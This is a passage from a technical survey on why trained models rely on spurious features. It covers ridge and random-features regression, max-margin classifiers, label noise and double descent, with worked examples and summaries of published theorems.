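This is 0.04 when C = 0.2 and 0.4 when C = 0.6, so a small C restricts the error only slightly.

Their first result concerns least squares without a penalty. For any training inputs that determine the weights, C averages exactly zero over the label noise. This follows from the decomposition of ŵ above, because the true weights contribute nothing to w_s and the noise is as likely to push C up as down. They also show that when n grows faster than d, |C| is at most of order log d/√d with high probability.

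Bombari and Mondelli conclude that the unpenalised model learns no spurious correlation. This is right for C, but the spurious weights can still add error. Suppose there are 400 core coordinates and 400 spurious ones, all with variance 1, and each spurious coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 with one core coordinate and none with the others. The true weight vector has length 1, and σ² = 0.25. At n = 1,000, C is zero on average and usually within about 0.05 of zero. But the squared spurious weights add up to 1.4 on average, so if the spurious coordinates become independent of the core, they add more error than the variance of the noise-free label. C stays small because the spurious weights point in random directions and their contributions to it tend to cancel, whereas the error depends on their squares, which can't cancel.

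### Why a fixed penalty leaves reliance at any sample size

From here on, the penalty λ‖w‖² is added to the average squared error, as in ERM, so its strength per example does not fade with n. Theorem 1 of Bombari and Mondelli concerns this version of ridge regression with Gaussian inputs and with n and d growing in proportion. They prove that C is then close to

C_Σ(λ) = w*ᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹P_sΣw*.

Here Σ is the covariance of all the inputs, and P_s keeps the spurious coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The vector Σw* contains each input's covariance with the label, and (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σw* is the weight vector that ridge regression would learn from unlimited data with penalty τ. Multiplying the weights on the spurious inputs by those inputs' covariances with the label gives C.

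A finite sample therefore acts on C like a larger penalty. Its size, τ, is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n)·tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ],

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In terms of the eigenvalues s_i of Σ, which are the variances of the data along its main directions, the trace is the sum of s_i/(s_i + τ). Each term is between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is positive and at most d/n. When n is above d, this gives

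λ < τ ≤ λ/(1 − d/n).

The chance that C differs from C_Σ by more than t is at most of order d·exp(−dt⁴/K) for some constant K, so the approximation improves as the number of inputs, d, grows.

With λ = 0.1 and 800 inputs, the upper bound on τ is 0.5 at n = 1,000 and 0.11 at n = 8,000. More data cannot reduce τ below 0.1. Even with unlimited data, a penalty of 0.1 moves weight onto spurious coordinates, because splitting the same prediction between two correlated coordinates gives a smaller sum of squared weights than using only one. The squares of two weights of 0.5 sum to 0.5, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1.

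In the example with 800 inputs, the measure has a short formula,

C = ρ²τ/((1 + τ)² − ρ²), with ρ = 0.8.

The table shows C and the excess error, which is the mean squared error minus σ². In the shifted column, core and spurious coordinates are independent at test time. The errors with a penalty come from Patil and colleagues' formula for ridge regression under distribution shift.

| Training examples | Penalty λ | C | Excess error in distribution | Excess error under shift |
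|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| 8,000 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| 8,000 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.034 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.014 | 0.057 |

At n = 1,000, a penalty of 0.1 cuts the error under shift from 2.8 to 0.45, even though it raises C from 0 to 0.17. The penalty removes far more error from chance weights than it adds through systematic ones. At n = 8,000, the same penalty raises the error from 0.077 to 0.10 because few chance weights are left to remove. Going from 8,000 examples to unlimited data would lower C by only about 0.01.

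Theorem 1 covers sample sizes proportional to d, so the last two rows are extrapolations. They are safe in linear regression because, with d fixed, the sample covariances converge to their population values and τ converges to λ.

The conclusion also depends on how one writes the penalty. Under the convention of Emneby and colleagues, a fixed λ is equivalent to a penalty of λ/n on the average loss, so the reliance it causes disappears as n grows. In the 800-input example, C is close to 1.8τ when τ is small, so C falls in proportion to 1/n if the penalty does. Chance weights fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

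### Which spurious features attract weight

Bombari and Mondelli derive three upper bounds on C_Σ. One is the strongest covariance between core and spurious directions, for true weights of length 1. Another is a constant divided by τ, so a very large penalty drives C_Σ to zero. Such a penalty isn't useful, however, because it also drives the model's entire output to zero.

The third bound is the most informative. Write Σ_cc and Σ_ss for the covariances of the core and the spurious coordinates, and Σ_sc for the covariance between them. Then

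|C_Σ| ≤ τ·b·(eig_max(Σ_ss) − eig_min(S))/(eig_min(S)·√eig_min(Σ_cc)),

where b is the standard deviation of the noise-free label, eig_max and eig_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and S is the Schur complement

S = Σ_ss − Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cs.

For Gaussian data, S is the covariance of the spurious coordinates given the core. If knowing the boat nearly determines the background, some eigenvalue of S is close to zero. The data then contain few examples of one changing without the other, so the penalty has more influence over how the weight is divided between the two. If the only core coordinate is the digit and the only spurious coordinate is its colour, both coded as ±1 with correlation α, then S = 1 − α², which is 1 when colour and digit are unrelated and 0 when colour always matches the digit.

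In the 800-input example, S has eigenvalues of 0.36 and the bound is about 1.8τ. At n = 8,000 with λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.19 and the true value is 0.12. At n = 1,000, the bound is much looser.

Bombari and Mondelli measure how simple a spurious feature is by the largest eigenvalue of Σ_ss. If a hundred background pixels of variance 1 all become bluer together, they vary along a single direction with variance 100, which is the largest eigenvalue. A tiny weight on each pixel then has a large effect on the output, so using the background adds little to the penalty. If the pixels varied independently, the largest eigenvalue would be 1.

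The effect of scale levels off, however, once the spurious coordinate's variance is much larger than the penalty. With one core and one spurious coordinate, a correlation of 0.8 and τ = 0.1, C rises from 0.04 when the spurious coordinate has variance 0.1 to 0.11 when the variance is 1 and 0.14 when it is 25, and it hardly rises beyond that.

*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) proves a related result for a two-feature Gaussian model with unlimited data. With a positive penalty, scaling down the spurious feature by any amount lowers the error on test data where that feature is no longer correlated with the core feature. The effect vanishes as the penalty goes to zero, because least squares without a penalty can exactly offset the change in scale by changing the feature's weight.

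In their Gaussian experiments, Bombari and Mondelli found that C rose with the largest eigenvalue of the spurious covariance and, when varied separately, fell as the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement increased. A penalised linear model trained on images would therefore rely more on a uniform tint that always accompanies one class than on a background that is just as predictive but varies in many unrelated ways.

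### Better in-distribution loss with more spurious reliance

People usually choose λ to minimize in-distribution error. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest in-distribution loss lies in an interval where C is positive and increases with λ. A slightly smaller penalty would therefore reduce systematic reliance but somewhat worsen in-distribution performance.

A small penalty shrinks the chance weights, which lowers the loss in proportion to τ. It also biases the weights in proportion to τ, but the loss depends on the square of that bias, so this raises the loss only by order τ². For a small enough penalty the reduction is larger than the increase, so the best penalty is above zero. C is zero when there is no penalty and rises as soon as one is added, because any bias towards smaller weights moves some weight onto the correlated spurious coordinates. The remaining step is to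 show that, as the penalty grows, the loss reaches its minimum before C reaches its peak.

In the 800-input example, C peaks at τ = √(1 − ρ²) = 0.6. The in-distribution loss is lowest at τ = 0.38 for n = 1,000 and at τ = 0.028 for n = 8,000, which correspond to the penalties of 0.2 and 0.025 in the table. Both values of τ are below 0.6, so C is still rising with τ at each of them.

This ordering holds only if the noise is modest for the sample size. If σ² is 1 instead of 0.25, the best penalty λ at n = 1,000 is 0.8. Since τ is always larger than λ, τ is then past the peak at 0.6, and a slightly smaller penalty would increase C. With the same noise at n = 8,000, the best penalty is 0.1, which is back in the range where C rises with the penalty.

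Bombari and Mondelli ran experiments on Gaussian data with 800 inputs and on a version of Color-MNIST with two digits, zero and one, in which colour matched the digit in well over 90% of images. For each dataset, they used training sets of 1,000 and 2,000 examples. As λ increased from near zero, C rose from near zero, then fell once the penalty was large enough to suppress the model's output. For the Gaussian data, doubling the sample lowers the upper bound on τ from 5λ to 1.7λ, so the same nominal penalty has a weaker effect. They report that experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, also supported the theory, although real pixels are far from Gaussian.

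At both sample sizes in the table, the penalty λ with the lowest in-distribution loss also gives the lowest error under shift among those listed, although C is higher than with no penalty. C leaves out the error from chance weights, which is most of what the penalty removes. A higher C therefore doesn't imply that tuning λ on in-distribution data makes a model worse under shift.

Patil and colleagues give conditions under which this holds more generally. If the true signal is random and spread evenly over all directions, the best penalty is

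λ = (d/n)·σ²/‖w*‖²,

whatever the covariance of the test inputs. One can then tune λ on in-distribution data and obtain the best penalty for the shifted data too. A signal confined to the core does not generally satisfy this condition. The 800-input example behaves as if it did, because every main direction of the data carries an equal share of the signal and the shift leaves those directions unchanged. If the spurious coordinates instead became much more variable at test time, systematic weight on them would cost more, and the best penalty could be different.

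Two other results from Patil and colleagues hold without an evenly spread signal. When n is above d and only the covariance of the inputs changes, the best penalty is never negative, even if negative penalties, which enlarge the weights, are allowed. And if one chooses the best penalty for the shifted distribution at each sample size, the error under shift falls as n grows relative to d. On MNIST digits, they found that this error fell steadily at five levels of shift as the training set grew from 25 to 200 examples. Choosing this penalty requires knowing the shifted distribution, however. They treat the penalty as a theoretical object and do not say how to find it from training data.

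### The hidden penalty of random features

A model can behave as if it had a penalty even when none was added. Bombari and Mondelli show this for random-features regression, a simplified neural network with one hidden layer. The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each result. Training fits only the linear weights on this layer's outputs. The number of these weights, p, can be much larger than the number of inputs.

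Bombari and Mondelli prove that when there are far more random features than examples, and n is proportional to d, the trained model makes almost the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs. Earlier work had established this kind of equivalence for training and test error. They needed it for the predictions themselves because C depends on the model's predictions on spliced inputs, which aren't included in either error.

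The hidden penalty arises because each random feature has a part that is linear in the input and a nonlinear remainder. At these sample sizes, the remainders of different training examples are almost uncorrelated, so together they act like independent noise attached to each example. Fitting with such noise has the same effect as a ridge penalty. Even if the explicit penalty is zero, the equivalent penalty is

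λ_hidden = r·d/n,

where r is the variance of the nonlinear remainder divided by that of the linear part. For the common tanh function, r is about 0.075. With 800 inputs, the hidden penalty is then 0.06 at n = 1,000 and 0.0075 at n = 8,000.

With these values, the 800-input example has a C of 0.14 at n = 1,000 and 0.014 at n = 8,000. With a fixed ridge penalty of 0.1, C fell only from 0.17 to 0.12 over the same range. An over-parameterised model of this kind can therefore start with considerable systematic reliance and lose most of it as the sample grows. A more strongly nonlinear first layer increases r and slows the loss of reliance, and an explicit penalty on the weights adds to the hidden penalty.

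The theorem does not justify extending the d/n rule to every sample size. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, study what happens when n grows like a higher power of d. While n is proportional to d, random features can learn only the linear part of a function. With n of order d², they also start to learn products of pairs of inputs, and at larger n they learn higher-degree terms. The nonlinear remainder then no longer behaves like noise, so the equivalence with linear regression no longer holds. A model could stop relying on a spurious coordinate by itself but use its product with another coordinate. With d = 800, d² is 640,000, so this is not a concern at n = 8,000.

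The number of random features also limits how far the rule can apply. Hu and colleagues show that when either the sample size n or the number of features p is much smaller than the other, the smaller one limits performance. If p is fixed, adding data eventually makes n much larger than p, and the error approaches that of the best model with those features. More examples of the same kind then bring little improvement.

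*How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) proves that random features regression and neural tangent kernel regression memorise spurious features less as they generalise better. Neural tangent kernel regression approximates very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. The result suggests that more data reduce memorisation to the extent that they improve generalisation, although the theorem does not relate memorisation directly to n.

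## Why do classifiers that fit every example prefer spurious features, and when does more data stop this?

A classifier that fits every training example has to memorise the ones its main features get wrong, which requires extra weight. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest total weight, so it favours a spurious feature when relying on it leaves less to memorise. More data usually stops this if the core feature is clean, because only the spurious feature then leaves examples to memorise, and their number grows with the sample. If the core feature is noisy, the number of examples to memorise grows in proportion to the sample size whichever feature the classifier relies on, so more data changes little.

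### The cost of memorising an example

Suppose each example has far more nuisance coordinates than there are examples. Let x_N,i be the nuisance part of example i, and let q be its squared length. Random vectors with this many coordinates are almost perpendicular, so adding a multiple of x_N,i to the nuisance weights changes the score of example i but hardly changes the score of any other training or test example.

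To raise the margin of example i by r, a classifier can add r·y_i·x_N,i/q to its nuisance weights, which adds r²/q to their squared length. If the core and spurious features already give the example a margin of m_i, the amount still missing is 1 − m_i, or zero if m_i is above 1. The total squared weight of a classifier that gives every example a margin of at least 1 is then

w_c² + w_s² + (1/q)·Σ max(0, 1 − m_i)².

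The max-margin classifier minimises this total. Multiplying the total by q/n gives an average loss on the core and spurious features alone, plus a penalty of q/n on their weights. The penalty shrinks as n grows, so for large samples the choice of features depends almost entirely on how much each combination of them leaves to memorise.

### When the core feature is noisy

Take 3,000 examples with p_maj = 0.9, a core noise of 1, a noise-free spurious feature and q = 1. Minimising the total for three kinds of classifier gives these results:

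| Classifier | Weight on core / spurious | Total squared weight | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 0.68 / 0 | 1,390 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Spurious only | 0 / 0.80 | 1,080 | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 0.56 / 0.68 | 670 | 1.4% | 58% |

The spurious-only classifier does most of its memorising on 300 minority examples. The core-only classifier has to memorise many examples from both groups, because core noise makes their margins too small. A classifier that uses both features needs the least memorising, but it gets more than half of the minority examples wrong. Doubling the sample would double the total memorising for all three classifiers and leave the weights almost unchanged.

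Sagawa and colleagues prove the comparison between the first two rows. Their Proposition 1 shows that some classifier can fit the data without the core feature at a squared weight of at most

c₁ + c₂·n_min/q,

where n_min is the number of minority examples and c₁ and c₂ are constants. They construct it by putting a weight of about 1.3 on the spurious feature, which is enough for every majority example, and memorising the whole minority. Proposition 2 shows that every classifier that fits the data without the spurious feature has a squared weight of at least c₃·n/q, because a constant fraction of the whole sample needs memorising. If the minority is a small enough part of the sample, the first total is smaller.

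Their main theorem extends this to classifiers that mix the features. It states that the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, with high probability, if there are enough nuisance coordinates and

- p_maj is at least 1 − 1/2001, with at least 100 minority examples;
- the core noise σ_c² is at least 1;
- the spurious noise σ_s² is at most 1/(16·log(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
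- the nuisance variance, which is about q, is at most n_maj/600².

The proof first uses the low-norm classifier from Proposition 1 to put an upper bound on the norm of the max-margin solution. A classifier within this bound can memorise only a small fraction of the majority examples. A classifier that relied little on the spurious feature would have to memorise more of them, so the max-margin solution must rely heavily on that feature.

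These conditions are extreme. They require a hundred minority examples and a minority rate of at most one in 2,001, so the sample must contain at least 200,100 examples, and at that size the spurious noise must be below 0.004. But the conditions set no upper limit on n. As n grows, the limit on the spurious noise tightens only logarithmically, and the limit on the nuisance variance loosens. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore may not help as long as the nuisance coordinates still outnumber the examples by a large enough margin.

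### Interpolation cancels the effect of reweighting

The usual remedy for a small minority is to give its examples more weight in the loss, so that each of the four groups counts equally and the background no longer predicts the label. This works when there are no nuisance coordinates. The second half of Sagawa and colleagues' theorem puts the worst-group error below one quarter when data is unlimited, p_maj = 1 − 1/2001, the core noise is 1 and the spurious feature has no noise. The exact error is 15.9%, the same as that of a classifier using only the core feature.

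Once a model can fit every example, gradient descent tends towards the same max-margin classifier with or without reweighting. That classifier has to give each example a margin of at least 1, and multiplying an example's loss by 50 does not change this requirement. Removing majority examples does change the solution, because it removes their margin requirements.

Sagawa and colleagues simulated this with 3,000 examples, p_maj = 0.9, 100 core coordinates of noise variance 100 and 100 spurious coordinates of noise variance 1. Averaging each set gives a core noise variance of 1 and a spurious noise variance of 0.01, close to the example in the table. They trained logistic regression with a reweighted loss on random features of the inputs, and varied model size by changing the number of random features. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the data. As the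 models grew, worst-group error rose to about 55% and levelled off, while average error improved. The simplified minimum-norm calculation gives a similar figure, 58%.

The problem disappeared when the spurious coordinates had zero mean, and so carried no information, and also when p_maj was 0.5. In both cases, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. When the spurious noise was varied, small models beat large ones only if the spurious coordinates were no noisier than the core ones.

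The pattern was similar on images. For hair colour in CelebA, they trained a ten-layer convolutional network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The models in the first two columns of this table were all trained on the reweighted loss:

| Worst-group test error | Best small model, reweighted | Models that fit every example, reweighted | Plain ERM, any size |
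|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

In the last column, plain ERM does badly at every model size, so a large model's ability to fit every example cannot be the only reason it relies on the spurious feature. In the simulation, the cause is the noisy core feature. Even with unlimited data and no nuisance coordinates, ordinary logistic regression would get about 54% of minority examples wrong. Fitting every example mainly removes the benefit of reweighting. A strong penalty on the model weights kept large reweighted models from fitting every example and restored much of that benefit, but it did not help plain ERM.

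Under plain ERM, larger models may even have lower worst-group error. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image and language networks, training each until it fitted nearly all of its data. Among pretrained networks, worst-group error fell with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and stayed roughly flat on CelebA. It also stayed roughly flat for networks trained from scratch. The minimum-norm argument does not predict the improvement, which probably comes from better features in the larger pretrained networks.

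### A clean core and more minority examples

So far the core feature has been noisy, which is enough to make ERM use the background at any sample size. A bird's shape, however, determines its label almost perfectly. Suppose that the core feature equals y exactly and the spurious feature equals B·a, where B is its scale. A classifier that uses only the core feature can then fit every example without memorising any. But it still needs a weight on that feature, and a classifier that uses both core and background can have a smaller total weight size.

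Setting the derivatives of the total squared weight to zero gives the ratio of the background's effect on the score to the core's effect:

ρ/(4·p_maj·(1 − p_maj)·n/q + 1/B²), with ρ = 2p_maj − 1.

If the ratio is above 1, the background outvotes the core on minority examples. With p_maj = 0.99 and q = 100, the ratio falls with the sample as follows:

| Training examples | Minority examples | Ratio if B = 1 | Ratio if B = 10 |
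|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.94 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

More data does stop the reliance here. The effect depends on how the number of minority examples compares with q/4, which is 25 in this case. Well below that number, the classifier can memorise the minority using small weights. Well above it, the ratio falls in proportion to 1/n. A large B lets the classifier use the background with a small weight, so it raises the ratio when there are few examples but makes almost no difference when there are many. Without any nuisance coordinates, memorising is impossible and the ratio is zero, as in the four-point arrangement of birds and backgrounds described earlier.

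The calculation assumes many more nuisance coordinates than examples, but the problem also occurs when there are fewer. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of data with 1,000 examples, 300 coordinates, B = 10 and p_maj = 0.9. A linear model trained by gradient descent fitted every training example, yet it classified only about 30% of minority test examples correctly, compared with about 90% of the majority. After 50,000 passes through the data, its accuracy was still below 50% on a test set with the opposite correlation. The training loss was by then about one billionth, so slow optimisation in the usual sense was not the cause.

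Their theorem explains why fewer coordinates than examples can be enough. The classifier only has to memorise the minority, here about 100 examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the background outvotes the core, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if n is large enough and

n_min < n/10, d ≥ C₁·n_min·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/n_min),

for some constants C₁ and C₂. When a classifier memorises the minority, its nuisance weights raise the minority's margins in proportion to d but disturb the majority's only in proportion to √d. With enough coordinates, the gain is large and the disturbance is harmless.

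The second condition fails if n grows while d and p_maj stay fixed, because the number of minority examples grows too. If d grows in proportion to n, the theorem still applies as long as the minority's share of the sample shrinks slightly faster than 1/log(3n). A larger dataset can therefore leave the problem in place if its inputs have more dimensions and nearly all the new examples come from the majority.

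### The geometric skew

In real data, core features seldom fit on one coordinate. Nagarajan and colleagues split handwritten digits into those below five and the rest, then passed the images through enough random features that a linear classifier could separate the two classes, making the core features fully predictive. But as they added training images, the shortest weight vector that could fit the core features with a margin of 1 grew longer. They suspect, but did not prove, that this happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder digits.

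This growth gives the background an advantage even without nuisance coordinates. Let w_all be the smallest core-only weights that fit the whole sample and w_min the smallest that fit the minority alone. Since the minority is much smaller, w_min is usually much shorter. A classifier can use the background for the majority and something like w_min for the rest, and so avoid the full cost of w_all. Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference in length a geometric skew. For a background with values ±1, they prove that the max-margin weight on it satisfies

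1 − 2√R ≤ w_s ≤ 1/R − 1, where R = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖.

If R is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so flipping the background makes the classifier misclassify an example with a margin of 1. If R is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. For R between 0.25 and 0.5, the bounds are too loose to be of much use.

In the digit experiment, the background agreed with the label at different rates in training but always disagreed with it in the test images. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose. A deep network failed in a related way after training on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with an added line whose colour was correlated with the class. Its accuracy dropped by at least ten percentage points when the line's colour no longer matched the class.

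Whether more data removes the geometric skew depends on how fast the weights grow with the number of examples, n. If their length grows as a power of n, such as n^0.3, then R is about (1 − p_maj)^0.3 at any sample size. For p_maj = 0.99, that is 0.25. If the length levels off because the sample eventually contains examples about as hard as any that exist, R approaches 1 and the background loses its advantage. Nagarajan and colleagues found growth over the range of sample sizes they studied, but this doesn't show whether it continues in larger samples.

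### The statistical skew

Gradient descent can approach the max-margin classifier extremely slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues show that this slow convergence produces a second kind of failure, the statistical skew, even on data where the max-margin classifier ignores the background.

The four-point arrangement makes this easy to see. Let the core feature equal y and the background equal a, with no nuisance coordinates, and use the exponential loss, which falls by a factor of e for each unit of margin. If the step size is small, the weights after training time t (the step size times the number of steps) are

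w_c = ½·ln[(1 + 2p_maj·t)·(1 + 2(1 − p_maj)·t)]

w_s = ½·ln[(1 + 2p_maj·t)/(1 + 2(1 − p_maj)·t)].

At first, every example has the same loss, so each step moves the weights towards the average of y·x. The background component of that average is 2p_maj − 1 times the core component, so the background's weight initially grows in proportion to its full correlation with the label. Later, the gradients shrink as the margins grow. The background's weight settles at ½·ln(p_maj/(1 − p_maj)), and its relative importance declines only because the core's weight keeps growing, roughly like ln t.

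With p_maj = 0.9, the ratio w_s/w_c is 0.46 at t = 10, 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. Halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues' general theorem gives the same 1/ln t rate for any data without a geometric skew, multiplied by a factor that increases with the majority fraction.

These formulas do not include the sample size. Ten times as many birds in the same proportions would leave the background's weight unchanged, so only longer training or a more balanced sample would reduce it. The consequences are milder than with a geometric skew, because a classifier with a ratio below 1 still classifies all four groups correctly. A ratio of 0.17 becomes harmful if, for example, the background signal is ten times as strong at test time as in training.

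Experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs isolated this effect in neural networks. The training set included two copies of every image, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no constraints to the max-margin problem, so any change had to come from how training proceeded. On both kinds of images, networks trained on the enlarged set lost more accuracy than networks trained on the original set when the spurious feature changed in strength or in its relation to the label.

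### Label noise and the number of examples needed

Mislabelled examples change the comparison, because a core-only classifier has to memorise them too. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) analyses this for data that the core feature separates perfectly before a fraction η of the labels is flipped at random.

A core-only classifier has to memorise the ηn flipped examples. A spurious-only classifier has to memorise the minority examples with correct labels and the majority examples with flipped ones, which makes

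n·[(1 − p_maj)(1 − η) + p_maj·η].

With n = 1,000, p_maj = 0.99 and no label noise, a classifier that uses only the core feature memorises 0 examples, and one that uses only the background memorises 10. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the counts are 250 and 255. The core's advantage halves, from 10 examples to 5, because the background matches the recorded label on flipped minority examples. In general, the background-only classifier memorises n(1 − p_maj)(1 − 2η) more examples than the core-only one, where η is the fraction of labels flipped.

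Theorem 4.2 of Qiao and Low weighs this disadvantage against the cost of the features themselves. They assume that the core takes more weight to use than the background does, as a complicated shape would compared with a plain colour. Let G be the gap between the squared length of the core weights in the core-only classifier and that of the spurious weights in the spurious-only classifier, and let C be the average cost of memorising an example. With high probability, the spurious-only classifier has the smaller total weight if

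G ≥ n(1 − p_maj)(1 − 2η)·C.

Solving for n gives

n ≤ G/[C·(1 − p_maj)·(1 − 2η)].

Below this sample size, the spurious-only classifier wins the comparison. For a gap of 20C, the thresholds are:

| Majority fraction | Labels flipped | Threshold sample size | Minority examples at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | none | 2,000 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 25% | 4,000 | 40 |
| 0.9 | none | 200 | 20 |

Without label noise, 20 minority examples are enough to offset the gap, however many examples must be drawn to get them. If the minority is ten times as common, the required sample is therefore ten times smaller. As the label noise rate η rises toward one half, the required sample grows slowly at first and then without limit. At η = 0.45 and p_maj = 0.99, it would be 20,000 examples.

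Qiao and Low write C as β²·d_N·σ_N², where d_N is the number of nuisance coordinates, σ_N² is their variance and β is the multiple of each memorised example that goes into the weights. For a fixed margin, adding coordinates lowers C even though d_N is a factor in the formula, because β has to shrink in proportion to 1/(d_N·σ_N²). C is therefore inversely proportional to the squared length q, as in the earlier calculation. A model with more room to memorise has a lower C and needs a larger sample before it stops preferring the spurious feature.

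They tested the account on synthetic data with 1,000 examples, 3,000 nuisance coordinates and p_maj = 0.99, so only ten examples were from the minority. The core and spurious features each had five coordinates with the same noise variance, 0.25, which removed the advantage that Sagawa and colleagues gave the spurious feature. Without label noise, logistic regression classified the minority almost perfectly. As they flipped more labels, the minority error rose far more than the majority error, and the boundary between the classes tilted towards the spurious feature. Adding data at a given level of label noise reduced the errors in both groups.

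They also trained a core-only and a spurious-only classifier on this data and compared the lengths of their weight vectors. With correct labels, the spurious-only vector was longer. As label noise increased, it tended to become the shorter one, while the gap between the feature weights changed relatively little. This is the mechanism the theorem describes, at least in data built to match its assumptions. On real benchmarks, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that methods that resist label noise do better than ERM.

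### What the threshold leaves out

A trained model may still use the background past the threshold, even if the core-only classifier has a smaller total weight than the spurious-only one. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for the spurious-only classifier to have the smaller weight of the two, but gradient descent may produce neither. Qiao and Low acknowledge that a classifier that combines the two features can have a smaller total weight than either. When the spurious-only classifier has a smaller weight than the core-only one, the trained model will therefore not be the core-only classifier.

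The clean-core example shows that the two questions can have very different answers. With B = 1, a classifier needs about the same weight to use either feature, so the gap is close to zero and the condition fails at every sample size in that table. Yet at n = 1,000, the background still affects the score 70% as much as the core does.

Treating the gap as fixed while n changes is probably the more serious problem. In the experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues, the weights needed to fit the core grew with the sample, and the gap would grow with them. If the gap is 20C at n = 500 and grows in proportion to the square root of n, the threshold for p_maj = 0.99 and no label noise is 8,000 examples, four times the value for a fixed gap. If the gap grew in proportion to n, both sides of the condition would grow at the same rate, and more data would never reverse the comparison. Qiao and Low observed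 a nearly constant gap, but they varied the label noise at one sample size, so their result doesn't show how the gap changes with n.

### Other ways to fit every example

These results all depend on gradient descent's tendency to find small weights. Another training method might fit the data equally well and produce a better classifier, but *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no method can do both.

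One theoretical result concerns data from two environments, such as two hospitals. In both, the label shifts the input along a core direction and a spurious direction. The spurious shift differs in size between the environments and may reverse at test time. Both directions are random and unknown to the learner. For any sample with more than 65 examples per environment, one can choose the signal strengths, the noise and the number of coordinates so that, with high probability, a simple classifier fits every example, every method that fits them with a given positive margin has an error of at least one half under the worst change in the spurious shift, and a method that does not fit every example has a low error under any such change.

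A classifier that fits all the data and ignores the spurious direction also exists in this setting, but the learner cannot find it. Because there are so many coordinates, any part of the weight vector that is not a combination of training examples has almost no effect on new data. Fitting the first environment with a positive margin requires putting some weight on its examples, and each example carries a little of the spurious signal. The spurious signal adds up along its direction faster than the core signal adds up along the core direction.

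The distribution in the theorem depends on the sample size n, with squared signal strengths of at most about 1/n, so the theorem doesn't imply that more data from one fixed distribution would be useless. If the inputs are noisy and the number of coordinates is fixed, no linear classifier can fit every example in a large enough sample, and the theorem no longer applies. Methods that use the environment labels may then work. In simulations, Wald and colleagues kept the sample at 900 examples and increased the number of coordinates. Several methods that use the labels clearly outperformed ERM with few coordinates but became about as inaccurate as ERM once there were enough coordinates to fit every example.

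## Can more training data increase reliance on noisy features?

More training data can increase reliance on noisy features in two situations. First, when a model can still fit every training example, adding examples may force it to put larger weights on nuisance coordinates, especially if some labels are wrong. This effect reverses once examples far outnumber coordinates. Second, data from a new source can introduce a spurious correlation that the original data did not have, and collecting more data from the same sources does not remove it.

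### The error peak near n = d

A regression with one core and one nuisance coordinate is enough to show the first effect. The true weights are 1 and 0, and three examples arrive in turn:

| Example | Core | Nuisance | Label | Core weight afterwards | Nuisance weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.11 |

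The second label is too high by 0.2. The first two examples differ only in the nuisance coordinate, by 0.1, so fitting both exactly requires a nuisance weight of 2. No weights fit all three examples exactly, and least squares on all three gives a nuisance weight of only 0.11.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, analyses this effect for d independent Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the sample when n is below d, and the ordinary least-squares weights when n is above d. If the true weight vector has length 1, the average excess error is approximately

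1 − n/d + σ²n/(d − n) for n < d,

σ²d/(n − d) for n > d.

With d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, the error falls to 0.19 at n = 900, rises to 1.0 at n = 990, and falls again to 0.10 at n = 1,100. Researchers call this pattern sample-wise double descent. Someone with 900 examples would need more than 1,050 in total to bring the error below 0.19.

The peak comes from the label noise. Each new example adds one direction in which the weights have to fit the data, namely the part of the example that earlier examples do not span. The average squared length of that part is d − n, compared with d for the whole example. At n = 990 it is 1% of the example's squared length, so fitting the noise in the new label takes a large weight along that direction.

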